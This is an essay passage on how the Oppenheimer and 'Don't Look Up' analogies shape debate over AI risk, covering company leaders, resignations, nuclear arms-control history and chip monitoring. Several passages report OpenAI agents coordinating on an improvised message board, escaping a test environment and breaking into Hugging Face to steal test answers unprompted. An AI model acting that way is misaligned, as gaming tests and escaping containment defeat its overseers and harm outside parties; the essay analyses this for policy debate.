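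The rest of the essay is about who will do the work. In 2018, Google employees protested a contract with the Department of Defense, and the company did not renew it. Microsoft employees objected to an Army contract a year later. Karp complains that many engineers will write software to place advertisements but not software for the Marines, although they owe their fortunes to the country the Marines defend. He is also suspicious of calls for a pause from a Silicon Valley elite that spent years presenting software as humanity's salvation. He ends with the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein and Szilard urged President Roosevelt to watch the new physics and take "quick action" if necessary. Karp says AI should prompt swift action now.

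Karp's case depends heavily on the claim that adversaries will go ahead whatever America does. He asserts this without discussing whether an agreement with inspections could change their minds. His case also depends on the owners being able to control the weapons. A threat is useful in bargaining because the side that makes it can also promise to hold back, and nobody can promise that for a system they don't control. Karp's guardrails show that he sees the danger, but he doesn't say what to do if the weapons are ready first.

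He also acknowledges an interest in the outcome. American and allied agencies use Palantir's software for "target selection, mission planning and satellite reconnaissance", and he says the company's interests and the country's are "fundamentally aligned". He may be sincere, but the policy he recommends would also bring Palantir customers. The Nation (2025) later described his programme as "a new global technological arms race", fed by close collaboration between government and industry.

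Karp and Schallenberg were both talking mainly about weapons, and both thought time was short and wanted some rules. Their policies are still nearly opposite, because they draw on different parts of the Oppenheimer story. Karp uses the beginning, when the scientists feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Schallenberg's remarks fit the years after 1945, when the bomb existed and states failed to agree on how to control it. Nolan's film covers both periods, so a viewer could come out agreeing with either man.

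Schallenberg and Karp disagree about the present. If states could check that their rivals were keeping to a treaty on autonomous weapons, Schallenberg's policy would be safer. If they couldn't, Karp could fairly say that only the honest side would disarm. He might also say that America should build first and negotiate from strength afterwards. The history of the atomic bomb is not very encouraging for that plan, since the United States built it first and the Soviet Union caught up anyway.

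Both sides can even cite Szilard. Karp cites his call for quick action in 1939, while the science magazine Nautilus cites his later opposition. In June 1945 he, James Franck and Glenn Seaborg urged military leaders to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before dropping it on Japan. He was consistent enough, since he wanted the weapon while Germany might be making one, but a speaker who mentions only one of these episodes can make him seem to support the speaker's side.

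Torenberg (2026), in *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, draws another policy from the film, based on Oppenheimer's meeting with Truman. Torenberg works at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He wrote the piece in March 2026 about Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, which was reluctant to give the American government unrestricted military use of its models. He imagines that a private company called McBombalds invented the atomic bomb in 1945. It offers Truman the weapon with a kill switch that disarms it over population centres, but keeps its own arsenal without the switch. Torenberg argues that if Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is right that AI resembles a nuclear weapon, we are already in that situation and the remaining choice is "whom to entrust" with it, which he thinks should be the American government.

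This is more a call for companies to hand over what they have built than a call to build. Torenberg concedes that the American government is not necessarily the most responsible steward, and his argument is strong against a company that claims to hold something like the bomb but also expects the government to treat it as ordinary private property. But he considers only the company and the state, and leaves out the kind of international agency that Oppenheimer argued for after the war.

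### Insiders' alarm

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes his posts, in which he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that those who make AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes. People at Anthropic had, he said, but believed they had to build the technology themselves because nobody else would act responsibly.

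That is Hinton's "normal excuse" applied to a company instead of a person, and Coxon attacked it. He asked researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "take this moment to call for different conditions". Some colleagues who had stayed at Anthropic agreed with his description. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend), wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Samuel Marks, another safety researcher there, wrote that developers carry on because they have commercial incentives and believe they are racing less responsible rivals.

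Journalists then invoked Oppenheimer. Nautilus wrote that AI scientists "seem to be having their own Oppenheimer moment". In Serbia, Kurir's *Veštačka inteligencija je stigla do Openhajmerove dileme* ("Artificial intelligence has reached Oppenheimer's dilemma") summarised a Newsweek analysis. The dilemma is whether a company should slow down and risk falling behind or go at full speed and risk losing control. In South Korea, the newspaper editor Cho Hyun-suk quoted the physicist Niels Bohr's warning to the young Oppenheimer in the film: "You can lift the stone without being ready for the snake that's revealed." Cho ended by asking who should assess the risks and who would bear responsibility for an accident, questions close to those Nolan had asked three years earlier.

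Coxon himself chose a different film. According to CBS News' *Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), he said the development of AI "doesn't look that different from say, 'Terminator,'" a series about machines that turn on humanity. That is closer to his worry about systems that improve themselves and escape control, since Oppenheimer's bomb had no aims of its own.

Oppenheimer is also an odd model for Coxon because Coxon spoke out before the disaster he feared, and against the wishes of much of his industry. In 1945 Szilard and Franck did that, while Oppenheimer stopped Szilard's petition at Los Alamos. Nautilus pointed out that Oppenheimer did not speak against the use of the bomb until after Hiroshima. "Szilard moment" would describe Coxon's resignation better, but far fewer readers would know what it meant.

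The alarm also carries a less definite demand than Karp's or Schallenberg's. Coxon told the Hindustan Times, in *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, that he had once assumed governments would coordinate a slowdown if it became necessary, and he plainly no longer trusted this to happen on its own. But "different conditions" could mean anything from more testing to a ban. Hall (2026) reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that security experts drew a more modest conclusion, that the AI incidents already on record called for tighter oversight and not for panic. One can support tighter oversight without settling whether Coxon is right about extinction.

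### Does the comparison flatter the companies?

Someone who compares their product with the atomic bomb is saying, among other things, that it is one of the most powerful inventions in history, and critics suspect that this is why people make the comparison. They can point to a dinner in 2019 where Altman, days after Microsoft promised OpenAI $1 billion, brought up the Manhattan Project to show how ambitious the company was. The technology writer Jathan Sadowski told New York Magazine that Altman sees himself as someone who will "create the thing that destroys us and save us from it".

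There was far more money at stake by 2026. In *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, Olson wrote that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of perhaps $2 trillion. She accused the company of circular logic for building the thing it says might kill people. Kurir reported that some critics call the talk of doom a dark marketing trick, and that Anthropic's value rose sixfold in a year when it was campaigning for regulation of its own industry. Some AI enthusiasts told Hindustan Times that Coxon's exit was part of a coordinated plot to bring in rules that would favour the biggest companies.

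A warning about AI can be hard to separate from a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" and warned that people could lose control of it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that he also predicted AI could become "the greatest contributor of progress across nearly every field". He may have been sincere, but an investor could still read the post as good news about Meta's products.

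Coxon anticipated the charge, writing "This is not a marketing stunt" and claiming that many executives tone down their fears when they talk to the press. His best evidence is his resignation. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) reports that he quit and accused companies of moving too quickly towards self-improving superintelligence. People who only want to raise a company's value don't usually quit and then attack it in public. Hinton also left Google before he spoke freely. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival, but he hadn't had to do it, so his statement is weaker evidence than Coxon's resignation.

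Resigning in protest is good evidence that someone believes what they are saying, but much weaker evidence that it is true. Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit, told Olson that he doubts the "intelligence explosion" is as real as people at Anthropic think, and Coxon's resignation has no bearing on whether Masad is right. Resignations also tell us little about the motives of those who stay. Their companies have a mixed record. Kurir notes that OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold, at considerable cost, after its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, but also that Anthropic had dropped a promise not to train models above certain thresholds without adequate safeguards, and had blamed competition.

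The accusation that the resignation was a plot looks weaker than the accusation that it was good publicity. Coxon told Hindustan Times that he decided to leave on his own and only then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. Those people quickly spread his statements, and some of their organisations have funders connected to effective altruism, a movement that spends heavily on reducing catastrophic risks. This was an organised effort to amplify him, but it doesn't show that anyone planned the resignation. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but condemned predictions of armageddon as irresponsible. Nvidia profits from nearly every big AI project, so Huang would have less reason to object if frightening the public were reliably good for business. But he may fear regulation more than he values the publicity.

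A company can benefit from a sincere warning, so the speaker's motive doesn't settle whether the comparison is flattering. That depends partly on how the speaker uses it. Altman used it in 2019 to express OpenAI's ambition and proposed no limits on the company, while Schallenberg used it to call for restrictions on the people who make and buy autonomous weapons.

In the film, Oppenheimer tells Truman that he has blood on his hands, and Truman replies that nobody in Hiroshima or Nagasaki cares who built the bomb: "They care who dropped it." Torenberg uses the scene to argue that the decision belongs to the state. But Truman's answer assumes that somebody decides to drop the bomb. If an AI system escaped control in the way Coxon fears, nobody would have given an order, and its builders would be among the first to blame.

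## Does building AI resemble building the atomic bomb?

Altman, Karp and Schallenberg all assumed that AI has enough in common with the bomb for lessons to carry over. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to give advice about AI. Hatz reports that critics mostly object that the two technologies are too different. She thinks they overlook what the differences can teach, such as that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a fair defence of scholars who set out the differences, but a weaker one of speakers who mention "Oppenheimer" and then recommend a treaty or a crash programme, because their advice may depend on a point on which AI and the bomb differ.

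### Who builds it

President Roosevelt approved the atomic programme in October 1941. In its most expensive year, the programme took 0.4% of America's economic output. The government paid for the bomb, owned it and kept it secret, and the people at Los Alamos held no shares in it.

Scott Galloway, a business professor and podcaster, objects to the comparison on this ground. In *Oppenheimer, Inc*, Galloway (2026) asks whether Americans in 1946 would have let Oppenheimer raise money from Sequoia Capital, a venture-capital firm, and sell nuclear weapons to the United Arab Emirates and Procter & Gamble. He complains that a few people collect enormous gains from AI while everyone else bears the risk.

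The joke is a stronger argument against private ownership than against selling. Procter & Gamble, a soap maker, had no use for a bomb, but ordinary organisations have uses for AI. Galloway himself reports that the Cleveland Clinic used an AI model to detect sepsis early, which helped cut its death rate from the condition by 41%. Business also had some influence on nuclear policy in 1946. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented America's plan for controlling the bomb, wanted private companies to mine and refine uranium.

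Still, AI companies have incentives that Los Alamos lacked. RealClearBooks' *The Oppenheimer of AI* (2026), a review of Sebastian Mallaby's history of the industry, reports Mallaby's conclusion that competition has overridden people's commitments to safety. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei, who runs Anthropic, ranks AI companies as a risk just after authoritarian governments, though he calls it "somewhat awkward" for someone in his position to say so. He points out that they control large data centres, know best how to use the most advanced models and may be able to influence tens or hundreds of millions of users.

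The Manhattan Project was a single government program, so Truman could have ended it with an order. A chief executive who halts work at one AI company leaves its competitors running and may lose customers to them. A government could stop all the companies in its own country by law, but that takes a legislature and a regulator. This makes it harder to apply to AI the lesson some viewers may draw from "Oppenheimer", that one conscientious person at the top could have changed everything.

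### Racing a rival who had stopped

The fear of a German bomb was sincere but mistaken. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, made this mistake the centre of a warning to people working on AI, *Are you really in a race?* (2022). Belfield recounts that Hitler decided against a full-scale programme in June 1942. His advisers thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. The physicist Werner Heisenberg also could not guarantee that fission would not ignite the atmosphere. German scientists continued some research but made little progress.

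Leo Szilard, who had kept the idea of a chain reaction secret for years, pushed for an American bomb because he thought Germany was ahead. Belfield thinks this may have brought nuclear weapons forward by as much as a decade, since the American government would have struggled to justify the expense in peacetime. He wonders whether international control would have been more likely to succeed if the bomb had arrived after Stalin died in March 1953. He says this is speculation, and it depends on no other country building the bomb first.

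His second case is the "missile gap". In the late 1950s Daniel Ellsberg was an analyst at RAND, a research institute that advised the American military. He and his colleagues believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range nuclear missiles, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number at four, when the United States had about forty. Fear of the gap had already led America to build missiles faster, and Ellsberg later wrote that he and his colleagues had made the world less safe.

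Readers of Belfield's essay raised two good objections. The first was that the scientists of 1939 could not have known what Hitler would decide in 1942, and that a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been bad enough to justify insuring against it. Belfield agreed that the scientists were arguably right at the time. The second objection was that he had chosen two cases that suited him. American officials also underestimated an enemy, expecting the Soviet Union to take about a decade to build an atomic bomb when it took four years. Belfield replied that he wasn't claiming mistaken races were the most common kind, only that people should check before joining one. He and a co-writer were more careful in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), conceding that not all "sprints" for new military technologies are mistaken.

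AI may involve two races, one between American companies and one with China. The American companies are plainly racing, since each can buy and test its rivals' products. In 1942, nobody could check German progress on a bomb this way. The race with China is harder to judge. Belfield worried that fear of a Chinese crash programme would lead Americans to start their own, and suggested looking for evidence such as top researchers who stop publishing, large new concentrations of computing power, and government spending. Some commentators in 2026 thought China was well behind. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies dominate the most advanced work and that slowing down would not necessarily end the West's lead. But products give only a partial view of any rival, because companies don't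 release everything they have.

The Manhattan Project scientists were working to beat Germany, yet hardly anyone left when it surrendered. Belfield remarked that stopping such a project is probably harder than not starting it, because by then careers and institutions depend on it. The "normal excuse" in AI, that somebody else would otherwise build it, has no equivalent of a German surrender, because if one rival drops out, people can point to another. Those who rely on this excuse would do well to say in advance what evidence would make them stop, since most of the physicists continued despite an unusually clear signal.

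### What the makers can do

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the project to deter Hitler. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb program, and he asked to leave Los Alamos. According to Ellsberg, whom Belfield quotes, Rotblat was the only scientist to resign for this reason, and officials threatened him with deportation to stop him from telling his colleagues why.

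Others stayed and protested. In the Franck Report, Franck, Szilard and others proposed a demonstration of the bomb. A month later, about 70 scientists signed Szilard's petition, which asked that America use the bomb only if Japan had refused to surrender, and that Truman make the decision himself. The signers also warned of an arms race that would put every city in danger of sudden destruction. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, kept the petition from reaching Truman.

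Belfield concludes that scientists had power and gave it up too easily, since the government could not have started the project so early without their advocacy or finished it without their work. He sees the same pattern after Oppenheimer and other advisers lost the argument against building the hydrogen bomb, when most people kept working. Ellsberg thought the only person to quit over it was his own father, who designed factories. But each scientist's power depended on what the others did. Rotblat's departure did not noticeably delay the bomb, and secrecy kept his decision from becoming an example to others.

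AI researchers are freer to speak than the scientists who built the bomb were. Coxon announced his resignation in a series of public posts, and nobody could have kept his reasons secret. Leaders of AI companies have also protested. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" came out in July 2026. In August, the blogger thezvi wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many people had grown far more alarmed after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thought much of the disagreement about slowing down came from different expectations of how fast AI would improve without intervention.

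On 12 September, Amodei (2026) took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve the capabilities of AI models, so that work on preventing risks can keep up. His reasons were that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and that agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he warned that more capable systems of this kind could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within six to twelve months, and hoped that slowing down would provide an extra year or two.

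He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, to check whether the companies follow the safety practices they claim to follow. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same.

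Szilard could only ask Truman, while Amodei runs Anthropic and could adopt part of his own proposal the same day. AI companies have also paused some work, and on this point they compare rather well with Los Alamos. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, and according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident of its additional safeguards.

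The pauses were short, though, and the companies themselves decided when to end them. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who had endorsed Amodei's essay, said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. The most capable systems would then stay inside the laboratories, where the Hugging Face attack started.

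Some critics doubt that Amodei is the right person to set the pace. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with him that a commercial race makes harm more likely, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race and boasting of a possible $30 trillion market ahead of its share sale. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes a similar tension at Musk's company xAI, which had raised $20 billion to speed up its work. A company in the lead has an obvious interest in everyone slowing down. That is a better reason to have outsiders verify a slowdown than to reject one, since a plan that benefits Anthropic can still be right.

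Oppenheimer and his colleagues had no such stake, but they also had less say over the risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. The choices it lists are the safeguards against misuse, the care taken in training, and whether developers are willing, or obliged, to hold back a model when something looks wrong. The bomb's designers could choose whether to make it work, but they had few other choices of this kind because the finished weapon belonged to the army.

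### One weapon or a general tool

An atomic bomb has one purpose, while an AI model can write a letter, find a tumour or break into a computer, depending largely on its user. Many critics of the nuclear comparison therefore group AI with electricity and the internet as a general-purpose technology, the economists' term for a technology with uses throughout the economy. Hatz reports that most scholars she reviewed refuse, for this reason, to call competition in AI as a whole an arms race, although they accept that there could be one in its military uses.

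AI, unlike the atomic bomb, is a general-purpose technology. This is a good argument against banning AI, because a ban would block sepsis detectors as well as cyberweapons. It is a weaker argument against limiting only the few most powerful systems. Electricity is also a general-purpose technology, and governments still have special rules for nuclear power stations.

Companies release AI in steps, so it is harder to tell when it becomes dangerous, and there may be no test after which everyone agrees that the world has changed. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that people could easily understand the danger of nuclear weapons, which they had seen at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The accident risks of AI are subtler and may sound far-fetched.

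The attack on Hugging Face was a candidate for AI's equivalent of the Trinity test. An opinion piece in Common Dreams (2026) describes how about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents set up an improvised message board during an internal security test, and how some escaped from the test environment. Between 11 and 13 July they got into Hugging Face's systems to steal the solutions to the test they were taking. Nobody had ordered the attack. It impressed Amodei, but it killed nobody, and most people could not have seen it happen. Alberto thinks plain negligence could explain the summer's break-ins, but not Trinity.

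In some ways AI looks more troublesome than the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe note that a country with enough protected warheads to strike back after an attack gains little from more of them, whereas nobody can see a point at which more capable AI stops being useful to an army. They also think nuclear accidents are easier to prevent than AI accidents, because a bomb is not an adaptive system. So the comparison can understate the danger of AI or exaggerate it, depending on whether a speaker has loss of control or Hiroshima in mind.

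### The plan to control the bomb

People who want a treaty on AI often look to the years after Hiroshima, when governments seriously discussed giving up the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe tell this story in detail. In January 1946 the American government set up a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency. Oppenheimer led the consultants who wrote its plan, and the committee completed its report in March.

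The consultants assumed that inspections alone would not be enough. They proposed a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, which would own every uranium mine and refinery and have a monopoly on all work that could lead to weapons. Countries could keep their own power stations, using fuel that the authority had "denatured", which people wrongly believed would make it impossible to use in a bomb. The authority would spread its plants over many countries, so that no country would have a great advantage if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs, materials and factories in stages, and would keep working on weapons until the authority existed.

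Truman chose Baruch to present this report to the United Nations, mainly because Congress liked him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report, so he changed it. Under his plan of June 1946, no country could use its Security Council veto in atomic matters, and violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack. The process would start with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources, before America had given up anything comparable.

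Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, saw that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Baruch wanted it to give up both before the United States decided whether to go ahead with a deal. Within days, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying existing ones within three months, which would have disarmed only the United States. Historians think Moscow didn't expect anyone to accept his plan. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's plan while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

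Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks would probably have failed even with better diplomacy than Baruch's. Any handover has to happen in stages, and each stage leaves one side more exposed. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have helped it plan an attack on Soviet factories. Stalin was committed to getting his own bomb. Many American officials thought the bomb was necessary to defend Europe, and few of them worried about an arms race they expected to win. Both countries continued their bomb programs throughout the talks.

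Some of these obstacles have close counterparts in AI. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think the Soviet Union rejected Baruch's plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They expect rivals to reject an AI proposal that locks in one country's lead. Amodei's proposal runs this risk. He wants to restrict sales of advanced chips to China so that China doesn't overtake America during a slowdown, and Alberto reports that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the essay an attempt to hold China back. Amodei can reply that he is offering talks rather than demanding submission, but Baruch could have said the same.

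*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, a study of possible AI regimes, raises a more general objection. It finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, treats the SALT agreements of the 1970s, in which America and the Soviet Union limited some of their nuclear forces, as a more hopeful precedent. SALT shows that enemies can agree on limits, but the two countries signed it when each could already destroy the other. A treaty on superintelligence would need rivals to agree before either was sure of its strength, and SALT is poor evidence that they could.

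The nuclear history is more useful to people who would accept partial control of AI. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) concludes that one powerful monopoly on a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than partial enforcement aimed at particular dangers. Countries did adopt partial measures for nuclear technology, starting in 1957 with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

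### Could inspectors count chips as they count uranium?

In 2023 several people proposed an agency like the IAEA for AI. The researchers Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel called for an international AI agency in The Economist that April. Altman and two OpenAI colleagues suggested something like the IAEA for superintelligence. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), by the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, notes that the UN Secretary-General had also taken up the nuclear analogy.

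Chesterman explains that the idea is harder to apply to AI because nuclear energy consists of well-defined techniques that need specific materials, which only some countries have, while software is easy to copy and hard to see. Hatz's review adds that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules, that private companies lead in AI, and that governments don't agree about AI's dangers the way they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima. Many of the works she covers therefore borrow from several institutions, including the one that sets standards for civil aviation.

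The most promising counterpart to uranium is the specialised chip. Training the most advanced models takes huge numbers of these chips, and only a few companies can make them, so a government or agency could in principle track where they go. In Hatz's account, Sastry and colleagues (2024) argue that this gives regulators a way to control AI that data and algorithms don't offer. Baker (2023) studied how inspectors verified nuclear treaties and thinks verifying AI agreements could become about as manageable if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods early. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives the full text of a proposed treaty, including ways to find existing chips and monitor them.

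Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Uranium gives off radiation that detectors can pick up, but chips don't. Trained models are a bigger problem because somebody can steal or publish their weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Other people can then run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train. Someone who steals a bomb design, by contrast, still needs uranium. Monitoring chips could therefore slow the development of new AI systems, but it would do little about a dangerous system that had already leaked.

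Uranium proved harder to control than Americans expected. General Groves believed that the Soviet Union lacked good ore and would need a revolution in extraction techniques to use the poor ore it had. Officials were so confident of their lead that many opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests. The Soviet test of August 1949 surprised nearly all of them. Governments that try to hold back a rival by restricting its supply of chips could make the same mistake, especially if they rely on the controls instead of finding out what the rival is doing.

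### A Manhattan Project for AI

Other Americans want to copy the crash programme but not the attempt to control its results. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human abilities in all areas. A year later President Trump issued an order for the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency and ambition with those of the Manhattan Project. The order mainly aims to give scientists AI tools, government data and computers, so the comparison relies more on the wartime project's prestige than on a shared aim. Common Dreams complains that Trump treats the Manhattan Project as a model rather than a warning.

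Max Tegmark objected to the commission's plan on the grounds of control, calling an AGI race "a suicide race". The winner of the race for the atomic bomb would own a weapon that did nothing until they used it, but whoever built an AI system beyond human control would not have won anything. The bomb programme is a good model for an AI programme only if the AI's builders know how to control it, and the commission's plan was about building AGI first.

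*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, raises a different objection to using the Manhattan Project as a model for AI. It argues that a state openly seeking a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke its rivals to sabotage it, possibly by attacking its data centres. This threat could deter every state from trying, which the paper calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine that neither superpower would attack because both would be destroyed. The paper therefore compares AI to Cold War deterrence instead of the Manhattan Project. Its full strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors and making America more competitive.

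Los Alamos was secret, but an AI project on that scale would need data centres big enough for everyone to notice, which supports the argument that rival states could sabotage it. The history of the bomb gives that argument less support. While America alone had the bomb, several generals and journalists wanted to use force to stop the Soviet Union from getting one, and even the pacifist Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten war. Truman's government never attacked, because the public was tired of war, officials thought an attack would lead to a Soviet invasion of Europe, and they knew so little about the Soviet programme that they thought they had years to spare. A state can only sabotage an AI project in time if it knows how close the project is to success, and chips and buildings don't reveal that very well.

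The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise that the commission and its critics share. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet. They expect it to change the world over decades, because businesses, hospitals and governments are slow to reorganise their work around a new tool, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They think people can keep control of AI without drastic measures, and they oppose policies modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. They argue that keeping powerful AI in a few hands would concentrate power and create single points of failure, and that society should instead become more resilient, for example by improving its defences against cyberattacks.

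If they are right, the makers of AI are not facing anything like Oppenheimer's choice, and the Manhattan Project is a bad model both for people who want to speed up AI development and for people who want to stop it. The sepsis detector fits their account well, since a hospital has to adopt it before it can save or harm anybody. The agents that broke into Hugging Face fit it less well, because they did their damage while OpenAI was still testing them, before any customer had used them.

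## How did "Don't Look Up" come to stand for ignored warnings about AI?

Nolan talked about AI while promoting "Oppenheimer", but McKay promoted "Don't Look Up" as a film about the climate, and other people applied it to AI. In the month the film came out, a critic listed AI among the dangers it might bring to mind. Sixteen months later, Max Tegmark based a whole essay on the comparison.

### Is it only about the climate?

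Most critics in December 2021 read the film as a climate allegory. In a Slate essay republished by Mother Jones, one critic accepted that reading but thought it too narrow, arguing that allegorical readings "can also function like blinders" because they emphasise one meaning and crowd out the rest. The critic thought the film also drew attention to nuclear tensions, pandemics, supervolcanoes, real comets and "the possibility of malevolent artificial intelligence". Scholars call these existential risks, meaning disasters that could kill everyone or wreck civilisation beyond recovery. Most of them get little money. The critic cited an example from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who notes that the Biological Weapons Convention has a smaller yearly budget than the average McDonald's.

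AI was one item on a list here, and "malevolent" suggests science-fiction robots. Tegmark later argued that a dangerous AI need not be malevolent.

The Slate critic also saw Isherwell, the film's billionaire, as a satire of Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos, who hope to save humanity by going into space and to make money from it. Isherwell's counterpart is less clear when the film is applied to AI. According to TIME, Musk advises Tegmark's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, and signed its open letter of March 2023 calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. He also owns an AI company, so he could be compared to either Isherwell or the astronomers.

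The journalist Matthew Yglesias went further in a Slow Boring newsletter essay, *"Don't Look Up" and the cinema of existential risk*. He thought the plot fit climate change poorly but suited dangers that "materialize suddenly and cause massive and rapid harms". He saw climate politics as more complicated than a fight between people who want to act and people who don't. Many committed environmentalists oppose nuclear power and carbon capture, and people who want solar panels on their roofs run into people who want to preserve historic buildings. The main difficulty, in his view, is that voters have to change how they live now, mostly to prevent later harm to people in other countries. He didn't accept that the press was the main obstacle, since the big American news organisations cover the climate constantly. He thought a comet involved no such trade-offs, because the government would give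 NASA more money and tell it to look harder for comets.

Yglesias did not mention AI, which passes only part of his test. Tegmark thinks AI could improve very quickly once it no longer needs human researchers, which would make the danger almost as sudden as a comet. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will change the world over decades, it looks more like climate change. AI is also closer to climate change in its trade-offs, because many people already find it useful and would lose something if governments held it back.

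He also wrote that threats like these sound weird because ordinary politics is about things that happen all the time, and that a candidate who campaigned on supervolcanoes would be a laughing stock on "Meet the Press". Extinction by AI probably sounded about as weird in 2021.

One of his readers thought the film was wrong even about comets. An astronomer who found one would post the measurements in a public database, others would confirm the orbit within weeks, and no government could keep it secret. The reader added that journalists tend to exaggerate such threats, so a more realistic satire would begin with years of false alarms that had taught the public not to listen. Both objections matter more for AI than for comets. Anyone with a good telescope can check a comet, but the companies that make the most advanced AI systems hold much of the evidence about them. And people who predict an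 AI disaster too early may make the public less willing to listen to later warnings.

Viewers who already worried about AI noticed the parallel too. In one online discussion, a viewer asked why the film's scientists had not banded together to stop the comet themselves, whatever the government did. Somebody replied that the writers hadn't written it that way, and that fiction is poor evidence of what people would really do. Others objected to the comparison because the film's threat is confirmed, while experts still argue about whether AI could cause extinction and have no agreed way of testing it. The question about banding together is still a good one for AI, because AI researchers, unlike astronomers facing a comet, could at least slow the threat down by refusing to work on it. That is roughly what Coxon asked them to consider in 2026.

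### Tegmark's asteroid

Tegmark is a physics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The institute's letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. About a month later, on 25 April 2023, he published *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023), a reply to the people who had dismissed the danger.

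He begins by imagining that astronomers have discovered a large asteroid heading for Earth, and that half of them give it at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. After all the scientific conferences and Hollywood films about asteroids, he writes, you might expect a mission to deflect it. He then repeats the passage almost word for word with AI in place of the asteroid, citing a survey that he says found the same odds among AI researchers. Some of his readers soon disputed his summary of the survey.

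Because the wording and the odds stay the same, a reader who would want a mission against the asteroid but not against AI has to explain the difference. Some might answer that astronomers can measure an asteroid's path, while AI researchers who fill in a survey are making rough judgements about something nobody has seen.

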